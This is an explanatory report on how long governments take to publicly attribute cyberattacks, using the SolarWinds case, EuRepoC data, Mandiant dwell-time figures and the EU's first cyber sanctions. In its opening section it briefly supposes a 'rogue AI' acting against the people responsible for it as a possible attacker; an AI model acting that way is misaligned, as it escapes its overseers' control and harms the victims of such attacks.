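# How long it takes to attribute cyberattacks publicly, and how the delay affects retaliation

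## The stages between an intrusion and a response

In cybersecurity, attribution means working out which machine an intruder used, who was operating it, and which state or organisation stood behind that person. The work is slow because intruders route their traffic through other people's computers, and some plant evidence that points to someone else, which is called a false flag. A government that has privately reached a conclusion may also wait before telling anyone. After a major intrusion, months often pass before a government publicly names the party it holds responsible. This interval is the attribution lag, and people disagree about its effects.

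One view is that the delay is useful because anger cools, diplomats get time to talk, and analysts who first suspected the wrong party can find their mistake before anyone acts on it. Another is that the delay mostly benefits the culprit, who goes unpunished and may continue in the meantime. The culprit could be a state, a criminal gang, or a rogue AI, meaning an AI system acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it. A victim who didn't know that a rogue AI was responsible might blame a foreign government instead. Retaliation here means any hostile act meant to punish the party blamed, from sanctions and expulsions of diplomats to cyber operations and military force.

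Both views also tend to treat "the delay" as a single stretch of time, which it isn't.

### Five dates and the gaps between them

Five dates matter in any given case:

1. The start of the intrusion, when the intruder first gets in.
2. Discovery, when the victim or an outsider notices.
3. Private attribution, when a government or company becomes confident who did it but has not said so publicly.
4. Public attribution, when someone (normally a government) publicly names the party held responsible.
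5. The response, which may include retaliation.

The first stage is the dwell time, the period between an intrusion and its detection. Its length depends mostly on what the intruder wants. An attacker who wipes a company's disks is noticed at once, but a spy copying email tries to stay hidden, and nobody investigates an intrusion that has left no visible sign. Herbert Lin (2016) points out in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that victims may notice the clues only long after the event, which makes the investigation harder.

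The time from discovery to private attribution depends on whether the victim kept its logs, whether foreign police cooperate, and whether an intelligence agency has a relevant source. It can be very short if an agency was already watching the attacker. Lin mentions reports that monitoring equipment already in place helped the United States attribute the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea.

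Once a government has privately attributed an attack, it must still decide whether and when to do so publicly. Further evidence cannot force that decision, and the government may announce its finding immediately or never. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, write that a government can tell the public, tell the adversary privately, or keep the knowledge to itself and perhaps a few partners. They treat publicity as a means to a goal, such as enforcing a norm or getting network owners to patch faster, so the right time to go public depends on the goal.

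The last gap, from public naming to response, can be negative, because a government doesn't have to name an attacker before responding. The five dates can also depart from the order above in other ways. For example, if a hacker boasts about a break-in, newspapers can name a culprit before any government has reached a view.

### What an attribution names, and who makes it

Private and public attribution can each happen in stages, because a government can know who carried out an intrusion in one sense months before it knows in another. Lin, a cyber policy specialist, uses an invented case to separate three senses. Someone takes control of a Defense Department computer in San Francisco through a computer in Arkansas, whose owner, Karen, knows nothing about it. The intruder is George, who is in Greece. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group whose boss, Sergey, is a close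 friend of Ivan, a senior officer in Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). Two weeks earlier, Ivan told Sergey over dinner that some activity at the San Francisco facility was giving him trouble, but neither man mentioned computers.

Attributing an attack to a machine means tracing it back through each computer the attacker used. Suppose an attacker uses George's computer in Greece to control Karen's, and attacks from hers. Investigators look up which provider owns the internet address the attack came from, then subpoena the provider for the customer's name. Any step can fail. The provider may have deleted the logs, or may share one address among many customers. If investigators do reach Karen, they can search her computer, perhaps find malicious software that keeps contacting an address in Greece, and repeat the process from there. If her computer were in another country, they would need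 that country's help or would have to break into the machine themselves.

Tracing an intrusion to George's computer doesn't prove that George carried it out, since someone may have stolen his login. Attributing it to a person therefore requires other evidence. In Lin's example, the malicious software has mainly been used by Chinese hackers, and a US intelligence agency has secretly infiltrated a Chinese forum where George once asked about security at the San Francisco facility.

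The third level is the responsible party, which here means deciding whether Russia is to blame for what George did. Ivan complained about a problem, and a friend of his may have solved it. Investigators could know every fact in the story and still disagree, because the answer depends on what they think a state is accountable for. Lin therefore says that this level raises legal, policy and political questions as well as factual ones. He also says that the level worth pursuing depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. A network administrator who only wants to block the traffic can stop at Karen's machine, while a prosecutor needs to identify George. A president weighing sanctions against Russia needs to know whether Russia is responsible, and that answer will usually come last.

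Public claims also come in several forms, and they differ in how much they commit the speaker.

- A security company may publish a report, as the American firm Mandiant did in 2013 when it tied years of commercial spying to a unit of the Chinese army. Companies can move quickly and need no diplomatic clearance, but their word does not bind any government.
- Officials may leak a name to reporters, which lets the public hear it while the government can still deny having said it.
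- A government may issue an official statement, alone or with allies, often with a stated level of confidence.
- Prosecutors may bring an indictment. The US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers in 2014. An indictment names individuals and commits the government to evidence that it believes would stand up in court.
- The attackers may claim the operation themselves, truthfully or not.

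Egloff and Smeets define public attribution as any public disclosure that ties malicious activity to a machine, a perpetrator or a responsible adversary, which includes a published list of hostile internet addresses. The narrower sense that matters for retaliation is a government naming the party it holds responsible. When people say how long an attribution took, they usually count to the date of that statement.

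### SolarWinds, 2019 to 2021

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software lets organisations monitor and manage their computer networks. Intruders got into the company and hid code in an Orion update, which SolarWinds then delivered to nearly 18,000 customers. The intruders went on to exploit a much smaller number of them, including nine US federal agencies. The case is a useful example because official documents cover most of it, yet only some of the five dates are firm.

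| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Start of the intrusion | January 2019 or September 2019, depending on the account |
| Discovery | November 2020 |
| Private attribution | Unpublished; signs of it from 18 December 2020 |
| Public attribution | 5 January 2021 ("likely Russian"); 15 April 2021 (Russia's foreign intelligence service) |
| Response | 15 April 2021, plus undisclosed measures without dates |

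The estimated start of the SolarWinds breach moved earlier after the case was supposedly settled. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, first dated the breach to September 2019 in *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021). Nine months later, GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) cited the company's chief executive for a start "as early as January 2019". Both dates refer to the breach of SolarWinds itself. For an agency that installed the update, the intrusion began later still, because the intruders began planting the hidden code in February 2020.

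The date of discovery is more certain, though it too depends on a company's account. FireEye, a security firm, said it detected an intruder in its own systems in November 2020, and it later told SolarWinds that Orion was compromised. The first government record is from 13 December, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to disconnect or switch off affected Orion products. In *Emergency Directive 21-01*, CISA also told agencies with the expertise to take forensic copies of affected systems first, which preserves evidence for later attribution. On 16 December the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) announced a joint coordination group. *Joint Intelligence Community Statement on the SolarWinds Orion Cyber Incident* (Marañon, 2020) reprints their statement, which named no culprit.

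No one has published the date when the US government privately attributed the intrusion, but press reports give some evidence of it. The Independent reported that White House officials had a statement ready on Friday 18 December accusing Russia of being "the main actor", and that they were told at the last minute to stand down. The report relied on one anonymous official, so it is weak evidence on its own. But on the same day Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told a radio host, on the record, that the culprits were "pretty clearly" the Russians. President Trump then contradicted him on Twitter, suggesting that it "may be China", according to DW's *Trump downplays massive US cyberattack* (2020). So within a week of the emergency directive, at least part of the government was confident enough to blame Russia, but the president was not willing to.

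The first official attribution came on 5 January 2021, 23 days after the directive. In their *Joint Statement* (2021), the FBI, CISA, ODNI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defends sensitive networks, blamed an actor "likely Russian in origin" for most or all of the compromises and described the campaign as intelligence gathering. The agencies qualified the finding with "likely" and named a country, but not its government or any agency in it. The FBI was still analysing evidence "to determine further attribution". In the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Statement of Sen. Warner on FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA Announcement* (2021), Warner, then vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called it unfortunate that the administration had needed over three weeks to issue "a tentative attribution".

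A new administration took office later that month. On 21 February its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the delay by saying that the White House had asked the intelligence agencies to "sharpen the attribution", and he promised a response in "weeks, not months" (CBS News, *Jake Sullivan on "Face the Nation," February 21, 2021*, 2021). He described the open questions as how the hack had happened, how far it reached and how much damage it did, and did not list Russia's involvement among them. The response came 53 days after the interview.

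The response to the SolarWinds hack came on 15 April 2021, together with the formal attribution. The White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) named the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and reported that the intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in that judgment. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), an official described this as an update to the 5 January assessment. The same day, Britain endorsed the naming of the SVR, while the European Commission blamed Russia without naming the SVR, according to The Record's *White House formally blames Russian intelligence service SVR for SolarWinds hack*.

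The retaliation was economic and diplomatic. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia with Sweeping New Sanctions Authority* (2021), the department sanctioned six Russian technology companies for supporting the intelligence services' cyber operations. From 14 June, it also barred American financial institutions from buying newly issued Russian government bonds directly from the issuer. The State Department expelled ten people from Russia's diplomatic mission in Washington. Officials tied the package to interference in the 2020 election as well as to SolarWinds, so the hack alone does not explain its timing. They called the measures proportionate, said repeatedly that they did not want an escalatory cycle, and disclosed that President Biden had proposed a summit to President Putin that same week.

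Attribution on 15 April 2021 came about 27 months after the earliest reported start, about 19 months after the start that GAO first gave, and about five months after discovery. If the cautious January statement counts as the attribution, the lag from discovery falls to between five and nine weeks. All of these figures are defensible, so a lag means very little unless its start and end points are given.

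### Acting on private attribution

US officials seem to have been fairly sure by mid-December that Russia was responsible, so none of those figures measures how long the government took to identify the attacker. Much of the remaining time went to a disagreement within one administration, the transition to the next, attributing the operation to a particular agency, and preparing a sanctions package that also covered a second grievance.

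A government that is privately confident about who attacked it can respond before it announces its attribution. Sullivan had promised tools "seen and unseen", and on the April call an official said that elements of the response "will remain unseen". No one has published dates for the unseen part, so outsiders cannot tell whether it came before or after 15 April. The Russian government knew of American suspicions before the fact sheet came out. In their first conversation after the inauguration, Biden told Putin that the United States would respond to a range of harmful Russian activities, and earlier in the week of the announcement he told him that a response to SolarWinds was coming.

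This matters for both views of the delay, because they depend on different periods. Leaders have a chance to correct a mistaken suspicion until they are confident enough to act, which is roughly when private attribution happens. The public cannot become angry at a named enemy until it hears a name, which may leak well before any official statement. The delay shelters the culprit only until someone retaliates, openly or in secret.

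Outsiders can usually see only the date of public attribution. If a government waits until it is confident before speaking, the public lag is an upper limit on how long it was in doubt, and the actual time may be much shorter. Cases it never discusses publicly have no public lag, though it may have retaliated in some of them.

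## How long attribution has taken in the incident datasets

Outsiders can at least collect the dates of public attributions, as the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) does every day. The University of Heidelberg leads this research project, with partners in Germany, Austria and Estonia. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024, which its staff found by monitoring more than 220 public sources.

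EuRepoC finds that most attributions come within four months of the start of an incident. Counted the same way, SolarWinds took 19 or 27 months. The two findings are compatible, but the four-month figure is easy to misread because EuRepoC defines attribution much more broadly than a government naming the party it holds responsible.

### What EuRepoC counts

The EuRepoC codebook (2023) defines an incident's start date as the earliest point at which an attacker got into the target's network or tried to. If the attacker used a phishing email, the incident starts when the email reaches the victim. The attribution date is the day someone publicly attributed the incident, so the lag between the two dates includes the whole dwell time. EuRepoC also records who first disclosed an incident, such as the victim, a security company or the attacker, but it doesn't use the disclosure date as the start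 date.

EuRepoC counts attributions by almost anyone, with codes for the victim, the victim's government, a security company, a news outlet, an international organisation and the attackers themselves. Leaks, indictments and technical reports all count, and so does a slogan that hackers leave on a defaced website. If a gang publicly claims a break-in the day after it happens, and EuRepoC's staff record the claim, the attribution has a lag of one day.

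EuRepoC publishes its timing results in the *Attribution Tracker*, an online tool that counts every attribution separately. SolarWinds would therefore give at least three entries for American officials alone: Pompeo's radio remark, the cautious joint statement of January 2021, and the formal naming of the SVR that April. If the start is taken as September 2019, their lags are about 15, 16 and 19 months. So "most attributions come within four months" describes statements rather than incidents, and an incident that five companies wrote up quickly counts for more than one that a single government attributed after years.

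Attribution also affects which incidents the database includes. An incident qualifies if it hit a political target or critical infrastructure, if politicians took it up publicly, or if a state or a politically motivated group carried it out. A theft from an ordinary company may therefore be included only because somebody blamed a state for it, and the same theft with no named culprit would be left out.

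### Quick claims and slow governments

EuRepoC found that most attributions come in the first four months, but a significant number come much later, and some take 50 months or more. Attackers' own claims and unofficial statements, such as leaks by officials, tend to come sooner than official statements and legal steps such as indictments. The average delay has fallen over time, though EuRepoC warns that old operations not yet attributed could still change it.

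EuRepoC's tracker used to go back to 2000, but it now includes only attributions covered since 2022, when EuRepoC's coverage of each incident became more complete. The cut-off applies to the attribution, not the incident, so a 2018 break-in that a government attributed in 2023 still counts, with its five-year lag. Older versions of the tracker therefore cover a different set of attributions from today's.

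In *2024 Cyber Activity Balance*, Bund, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp found that attribution time in the European data had dropped continuously since 2020, both for attributions by actors based in the EU and for incidents with targets there. They explain the drop partly by attackers publicizing their own attacks. Ransomware gangs, who lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, advertise their break-ins to put pressure on the victim. Hacktivists, or hackers with a political cause, also want attention, and both groups may exaggerate what they did. Governments and security companies now also take about the same time to attribute attacks, which the researchers read as a sign of closer coordination. Of these explanations, only closer coordination relates to governments naming attackers faster.

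Individual governments can still take years to attribute an attack. In November 2020 a unit of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, broke into three Estonian ministries, which lost thousands of confidential documents. Estonia publicly blamed the unit in September 2024, 46 months later. It had never officially attributed a cyber operation to a foreign state before, and Bund and colleagues suggest that trying out the procedure and combining the announcement with legal measures may have lengthened the delay.

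*2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) describes two more cases. In May 2025 Czechia, the EU and NATO responded publicly to a Chinese breach of the Czech foreign ministry's network. The breach dated from 2022, so the lag was between 29 and 41 months. Hackers breached Germany's air traffic control organisation in August 2024, and media reports pointed to Russia shortly afterwards. The German government did not blame APT28, a hacking group sponsored by the Russian state, until 2025.

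### How much of the lag is dwell time

The best-known figures on dwell time come from Mandiant, which reports each year on the break-ins it has investigated. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for its 2025 cases, up from 11 the year before. The median was 146 days in 2015, according to SecurityWeek.

The 14-day figure covers very different kinds of intrusion. Ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid, and in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases the victim first heard of the break-in from the attacker. The median was 122 days both for cyber espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Dwell time averaged 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden access program that intruders install on network equipment.

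Dwell time's share of the lag depends on when public attribution comes. The table gives that share for three dwell times and three possible attribution dates.

| Dwell time | Attributed 6 months after the start | 12 months after | 24 months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (median, all cases) | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| 122 days (median, espionage) | 67% | 33% | 17% |
| 393 days (mean, BRICKSTORM) | Not yet discovered | Not yet discovered | 54% |

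SolarWinds was more extreme than any of these. The intruders went unnoticed inside the company for 14 of the 19 months between the intrusion and public attribution, or 22 of 27 if the earlier start date is right. Dwell time therefore made up roughly three quarters to four fifths of the lag.

At least half of the espionage intrusions that Mandiant investigated went unnoticed for 122 days, or four months. If those cases are typical, at most half of all espionage intrusions could have been attributed within four months, even if attribution immediately followed discovery. EuRepoC found that a majority of incidents were attributed that quickly, so many of them must be of other kinds, such as attacks that the attackers claimed themselves and disruptions that everyone noticed on the day.

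The start date of an intrusion is often uncertain. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, points out that organisations commonly keep their logs for 90 days. After an intrusion of nearly 400 days, the record of how the intruder got in is gone, and investigators may have to work from later traces. If they do, both the dwell time and the attribution lag measured from the start will look shorter than they were. Mandiant's medians also leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered yet, some of which may be very long.

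### Incidents that nobody attributes

An average attribution lag leaves out incidents that nobody has attributed, however old they are, because they have no lag to measure.

Most incidents in the EuRepoC dataset had no official attribution in 2023. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) counted 259 incidents that the victim's own government had attributed as of August. EuRepoC already held 1,643 incidents in April, so the share was about 16%, or less if the total had grown by August. The median time from incident to official attribution can therefore be calculated only for the minority that received one.

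Some of the unattributed incidents were probably hard to solve, and leaving them out makes attribution look quicker than it is. Others may have been attributed privately. ORF America, a think tank, says governments attribute few incidents publicly because they may do better to respond covertly and because a public statement may expose their intelligence sources. EuRepoC also acknowledges in *Data collection and processing* that it covers only publicly reported incidents, and that the number nobody detected or disclosed may be large.

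EuRepoC's researchers have described the unattributed share in ways that are hard to reconcile. On the tracker page, they write that the vast majority of recorded incidents are attributed at some point. Rottinger and colleagues describe a pattern in which most incidents are unattributed, and a rise in such incidents. Timing probably explains part of the difference, since Rottinger and colleagues were writing in February 2026 about incidents from 2025, some of them only weeks old.

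Of the 41 ransomware attacks in EU countries that Rottinger and colleagues tracked for 2025, 23 were publicly attributed to a gang, but most of those attributions did not name a country. These cases count as attributed, but the attributions may not be specific enough for a government deciding whom to sanction.

### Which cases become public

A database built from public reports contains only incidents that somebody wanted to publicise or could not hide. These incidents differ from unreported ones in ways that affect how long public attribution takes.

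A set of cases with a lot of sabotage will show shorter lags between the start of an operation and its attribution than a set made up of espionage, because visible damage means a short dwell time. SWP (2024), a German research institute and EuRepoC partner, also notes that governments have focused their public attributions on operations that destroy data or disrupt services. It suggests that the visible damage may add to public pressure.

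News coverage is similarly skewed. EuRepoC's *EU Media Reporting Tracker* follows selected newspapers and broadcasters in nine EU countries, which reported only 6% of the incidents EuRepoC has recorded since January 2023. Distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working, made up 30% of the incidents they reported but only 15% of the database. The reports appeared on average eight months after the incident began, and in one case 108 months after. That average is compatible with most attributions arriving within four months, because a few very old cases can raise an average a lot while barely changing the median.

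The mix of incidents in the data has also changed, which can lower the average lag even if no one attributes attacks faster. In early 2023, EuRepoC began recording all operations against critical infrastructure, whether or not they involved a state or a political target, which brought in more ordinary crime. If a database holds ten espionage cases with a lag of 20 months each, adding ten ransomware cases that the gangs claimed after one month lowers the average to 10.5 months. EuRepoC made its change in the middle of the period over which Bund and colleagues observed the decline.

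Security companies also have a large influence on the data. Within the EU, EuRepoC records the largest share of attributions from Slovakia because a large security company there publishes them regularly. Worldwide, American actors, including both companies and agencies, attribute most often. The lags partly reflect how long a commercial research team takes to write a report.

### Why recent incidents look fast

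Recent incidents have not had time to show long attribution lags, which can make the average lag look too short. For example, if attribution always takes 3, 12 or 36 months, with a third of incidents in each group, the true average is (3 + 12 + 36) / 3 = 17 months. A researcher who looks at these incidents 18 months after they began would see attributions only for the 3-month and 12-month groups, and would calculate an average of (3 + 12) / 2 = 7.5 months.

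The result depends on how long the researcher waits:

| Time since the incidents began | Share attributed so far | Average lag among those |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | One third | 3 months |
| 18 months | Two thirds | 7.5 months |
| 48 months | All | 17 months |

These rows could equally be three groups of incidents that began in different years, all observed on the same day. A chart of them would show the average lag falling from 17 months to 3 over three and a half years, even though the speed of attribution had not changed.

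Something similar probably affects the European decline. Bund and colleagues' February 2025 report gives yearly averages for 2018 to 2024. EuRepoC's *Glossary* defines the average as the time from an incident's starting year to its attribution. If the averages group incidents by starting year, no incident from 2024 could have a lag of more than about 14 months, while one from 2018 could have a lag of seven years. The Estonian case, which took 46 months, would raise the 2020 average, but an equally slow case from 2024 would not appear until late 2027 at the earliest.

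One remedy is to give every incident the same amount of time to be attributed. Instead of an average lag, a researcher can calculate the share of incidents attributed within 12 months of their start, using only incidents at least 12 months old and keeping the unattributed ones in the total. In the invented example, that share is two thirds for every year, which correctly shows no change. EuRepoC codes both dates the calculation needs. Calculating the share separately for official attributions would also prevent the gangs' own claims from determining the trend.

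Grouping by the date of attribution, as the current tracker does, avoids this problem because slow cases are counted whenever they are finally resolved. A smaller problem is that it underestimates the average delay when the number of incidents is growing. In the invented example, attributions made this month come from incidents that began 3, 12 and 36 months ago. If incidents double every year, the batch from 36 months ago is only a quarter as large as the one from 12 months ago, and the average comes out at about 9 months instead of 17. EuRepoC recorded steady growth in operations against EU targets from 2020 to 2024, partly because it widened its criteria. In 2025 the number fell from 211 to 179, which would make the average too long instead.

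Some of the decline may still be real, since better forensic methods and closer work between governments and security companies would plausibly shorten the time from discovery to a public statement. But we can't determine from the averages how much of the decline is real, or whether the governments that name attackers have become any faster.

### Official attributions

Two other collections include only statements by governments, not those by companies or hackers, so on the face of it they are more relevant to retaliation.

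Rupp and Paulus, who worked at a Berlin think tank, compared 164 official attributions of cyber operations to foreign states. The United States made 109 of them, Germany 32, Australia 17 and Japan 6. The 13 parameters they used include which agency spoke, through which channel, how precisely it named the culprit, whether it cited evidence and how confident it said it was, but not how long attribution took. They found that many statements mention when the operation took place, so a researcher could calculate the lag from the start of the operation in those cases. Calculating the lag from discovery would require another source, because victims and governments don't reliably publish the date of discovery.

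The findings bear on timing indirectly. Governments have become more specific about whom they blame and increasingly coordinate their statements with allies. Each change could add weeks or months to the last stage before publication, even as investigators get better at identifying the attacker. The 164 cases don't show which effect is larger.

*Re-ordering accountability* (2026), an article in the journal *Contemporary Security Policy*, uses EuRepoC's data to identify 20 joint attributions between 2015 and 2025, in which two or more states publicly named the same actor. It sorts them by how the states coordinated: national statements issued at the same time, endorsements by an alliance or regional body, joint technical advisories, and packages of joint action. Endorsements were the most frequent. The article traces patterns in targets, coalitions and escalation, but again not in elapsed time.

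The early joint attributions mostly concerned disruptive operations linked to Russia, and from 2023 onward espionage and intrusions into critical infrastructure linked to China became more prominent. Because espionage has a longer dwell time, the lag from the start of an intrusion to a joint attribution should now be longer, even if allied governments take as long as before to agree on a statement. The lag from discovery would then be unchanged. Separating the two lags requires the date of the official statement in each case, which is the kind of evidence that Lee's study of US attributions uses.

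## Why naming an attacker takes weeks, months or years

After an intrusion is discovered, analysts and officials try to become more certain about who was responsible. Before making an official statement, they also decide what to say, how much evidence to show and which allies should join in. These decisions can take longer than the investigation.

### From the first clue to a suspect

Investigators first have to establish that an attack took place. In *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution*, Ariel Levite points out that an anomaly in a computer system may also come from a technical failure or human error, and that ruling these out can take considerable time. For example, Stuxnet, malicious software written to damage Iran's uranium centrifuges, caused malfunctions that Iranian engineers seem at first to have taken for ordinary faults.

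If the cause is an intruder, analysts copy the affected machines to preserve the evidence, go through the logs and take apart any malware. This mostly shows how the attack worked. SWP's *Attribution* (2021) covers the five attacks behind the European Union's first cyber sanctions, including the 2015 breach of the German parliament, the Bundestag. In that breach, investigators could show that at least 16 gigabytes of data had gone to about nine suspicious servers, but the exact amount and the contents are unknown.

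The effort put into investigating an attack depends on the damage. Rid and Buchanan write in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014) that a company or agency that sees no obvious harm may improve its defences and skip the investigation. Attribution of espionage can therefore be delayed twice, because victims find it late and may then treat it as less urgent.

Analysts also compare the attackers' tools, servers and habits with those from earlier intrusions, and they often find a suspect this way. In May 2017 a worm called WannaCry locked about 230,000 computers and demanded payment to release them. The security firm Symantec found earlier versions that resembled the tools of Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, and the attackers had reused file passwords from the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. But hacking groups copy one another and divide the work, so shared code may identify the developer without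 identifying who launched the attack. Attackers can also plant false clues, such as Russian language settings.

Secret intelligence can help establish who carried out an attack and for whom they worked, which forensics leaves open. SWP cites media reports that Dutch intelligence hacked into a Russian group's network in 2014 and watched its members through security cameras in their building. An agency without such access can hardly gain it in time for a particular case.

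Officials then have to agree how sure they are. Rid and Buchanan argue that uncertainty tends to grow as the question moves from how the intruders got in to who sent them and why, because the later answers depend more on judgement. They think that less time leads to a worse attribution, and that political events may move faster than the analysis. If the stakes are high enough, a second team may repeat the whole process, which takes longer but can catch a mistake. Officials also have to choose between terms such as "likely" and "highly likely" so that decision-makers know how much doubt is left.

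### From a suspect to a statement

By this point a government may have privately attributed the attack, and the remaining delay is mostly political. Levite finds that when senior Western officials acknowledge an attack at all, they more often than not blame a state without at first naming it, even when they are highly confident which one it was. He thinks this gives them time to consider a response and try quiet diplomacy. Some people credit slow attribution with a similar benefit, but here officials delay on purpose, after most of their doubt has gone. His finding rests on his reading of the record, not on a count of cases.

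Agencies sometimes hold back because publishing evidence can alert attackers and make them harder to watch. When the security firm Kaspersky reported on a spying campaign called Careto in 2014, its operators dismantled it within an hour, according to Rid and Buchanan. Officials sometimes hint instead. In October 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described a virus that had struck the Saudi oil company Aramco, and a few paragraphs later he mentioned Iran's efforts in cyberspace. The press took this as an accusation, although he had never linked the two. Rid and Buchanan think officials are too secretive. Publishing details makes an accusation more credible and lets outside experts check the analysis and add to it. This can reduce uncertainty, but only after the attacker has been named.

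Jon Bateman, another contributor to the collection, lists further reasons for silence. The accused state may retaliate, or the government may be negotiating with it about something more important. Naming the attacker may also create domestic pressure for stronger retaliation than the government wants or can carry out. Officials who delay for this last reason are trying to avoid escalation, which supports the view that delay calms a dispute, at least as an account of their motives.

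Lawyers have to settle what the evidence allows the government to claim and do. To indict someone, prosecutors must persuade a judge or grand jury that there is probable cause to believe the person committed a crime (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). Secret intelligence is of limited use for this, so a government can be sure of a culprit and still be unable to charge anyone. Other legal consequences depend on whether a state was involved. American prosecutors can charge economic espionage only if a foreign government was behind it (Eichensehr, 2020), and an insurer might refuse to pay for damage from an attack that the government has called an act of war.

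International law is less settled. When hackers are not state employees, the International Court of Justice asks whether the state had "effective control" of them, a strict test that is hard for outsiders to prove. A legal chapter in the Perkovich collection finds no clear rules on how much evidence an accusation needs, and no defined consequences for a government that accuses the wrong state. It suggests requiring "clear and convincing" evidence. Legal review can expose a weak case, but most of the time it takes is spent choosing a response that the evidence will support.

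Bateman points out that US law requires the government to publicly name the targets of its sanctions and prosecutions, but doesn't require a public accusation before a cyber counterstrike. Slow public attribution therefore delays sanctions and prosecutions, while the government can still retaliate covertly.

A government seeks its allies' support last, because it has to share some of its intelligence before they can judge the claim for themselves. SWP writes that each EU member state decides on attribution for itself and is reluctant to share intelligence that might reveal what its own agencies can do. Sometimes the countries in a joint statement have each confirmed the claim independently, but Levite finds that some US allies who would otherwise say nothing join because Washington asks them to.

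### Five attacks and the EU's first cyber sanctions

SWP's five cases show how long these steps can take together. The table counts the time from the start of each operation, rounded to the nearest month where the dates allow. NotPetya was destructive malware that spread from Ukrainian tax software. Cloud Hopper was a spying campaign against companies that run other firms' computer systems. The attempt to break into the network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague failed. The Five Eyes are an intelligence-sharing group made up of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

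| Operation | Start | Formal public attribution | EU sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 18 December 2017, US and Britain (7 months) | July 2020 (39 months), on a North Korean state-owned company |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | Mid-February 2018, Five Eyes (8 months) | July 2020 (37 months), on a GRU unit |
| Cloud Hopper | 2016 | December 2018, US (2 to 3 years) | July 2020 (3½ to 4½ years), on two Chinese men and a company |
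| Bundestag | 30 April 2015 | May 2020, Germany (60 months) | October 2020 (66 months), on a GRU unit and two officers |
| OPCW (attempt) | 13 April 2018 | 4 October 2018, Netherlands (6 months) | July 2020 (28 months), on four GRU officers |

For WannaCry, the technical work went quickly. Symantec linked the attack to Lazarus before the end of May, and in June the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, linked it to North Korean intelligence with "moderate certainty". The formal statement followed six months later, though SWP elsewhere dates the American attribution to June and the British one to October. Reaching a standard of evidence fit for a court took 16 months from the attack. In September 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, using evidence from about 1,000 email and social media accounts and 85 international letters.

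NotPetya was harder to attribute. It demanded a ransom like ordinary criminal malware, and analysts only later discovered that it destroyed data permanently. They could link it to several known hacking groups, but they did not know whether these were the same people or how any of them related to the Russian state. By January 2018, according to the Washington Post, the CIA was highly confident that Russian military intelligence (the GRU) was behind it, and the Five Eyes blamed the Russian government the following month. Britain linked the groups to the GRU in October 2018, the US and Britain named a particular unit in February 2020, and American prosecutors indicted six of its officers that October, 40 months after the attack. German police opened an investigation in 2017 but never gathered enough evidence for an arrest warrant.

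The Cloud Hopper hackers broke into IT service providers and used that access to reach the providers' clients. They left few traces, and the providers withheld information about which clients had been affected because they feared liability. The delay in naming the hackers was largely due to a lack of evidence. Political decisions took little time once the United States had acted in December 2018, and Germany endorsed the accusation a day later.

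The Bundestag case took the longest of the five to attribute, although suspicion arose among the quickest. In June 2015 Claudio Guarnieri, an independent researcher working for the parliament's Left Party group, suggested the Russian group APT28. The head of Germany's domestic intelligence service pointed to an unnamed foreign intelligence service that month, and to Russia a year later. In autumn 2018 the government said it was almost certain that the GRU was behind APT28, and in May 2020 Chancellor Merkel spoke of "hard evidence". SWP mentions two complications. Parliament needed help from security agencies that answer to the executive, one of which had earlier kept members of the Left Party under surveillance. The German police also relied on findings American investigators published after the 2016 hack of the Democratic Party, so part of the German case had to wait for the American investigation.

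The attempted hack of the OPCW comes closest to showing how long the later steps take by themselves. Following a British tip, Dutch military intelligence caught four GRU officers in a hotel car park beside the OPCW building, with a rental car full of equipment for impersonating the organisation's wireless network. Their phone logs linked them to GRU headquarters. The Dutch government expelled them the next day but did not name them publicly for nearly six months. Analysts spent some of that time on the seized equipment, which revealed earlier operations in Malaysia and Brazil. American prosecutors had asked the Dutch for legal assistance in August, and they charged seven GRU officers on the day of the Dutch announcement. Coordination probably explains much of the wait, although SWP does not say so.

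The sanctions took at least another five months in every case, and more than two years for WannaCry and NotPetya. The EU had no cyber sanctions law until 17 May 2019, so a large part of that wait was for the law itself. The EU's own procedure took the next 14 months. All the member states had to agree, only about six of them were able to attribute attacks and willing to share what they knew, and the people sanctioned could challenge the evidence in the EU's court. SWP concludes that the Five Eyes coordinate much faster. It also questions what the sanctions achieved, since every case brought the same travel bans or asset freezes, and some of the Russian officers were already under identical measures.

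### Four channels in the American government

The United States has no single process either. Heajune Lee's honours thesis at Stanford University, *Strategic Publicity* (2021), compiled the US government's public attributions to other states from 2010 to 2020, along with their timing. Lee found that attributions came through four separate channels. CISAC's 2021 summary of her talk on the thesis, also titled *Strategic Publicity*, lists these as technical alerts, criminal charges, official policy statements and unofficial policy statements. Each has its own requirements. Prosecutors need a case, and a formal statement needs clearance from senior officials, but an unofficial remark needs only one person willing to make it.

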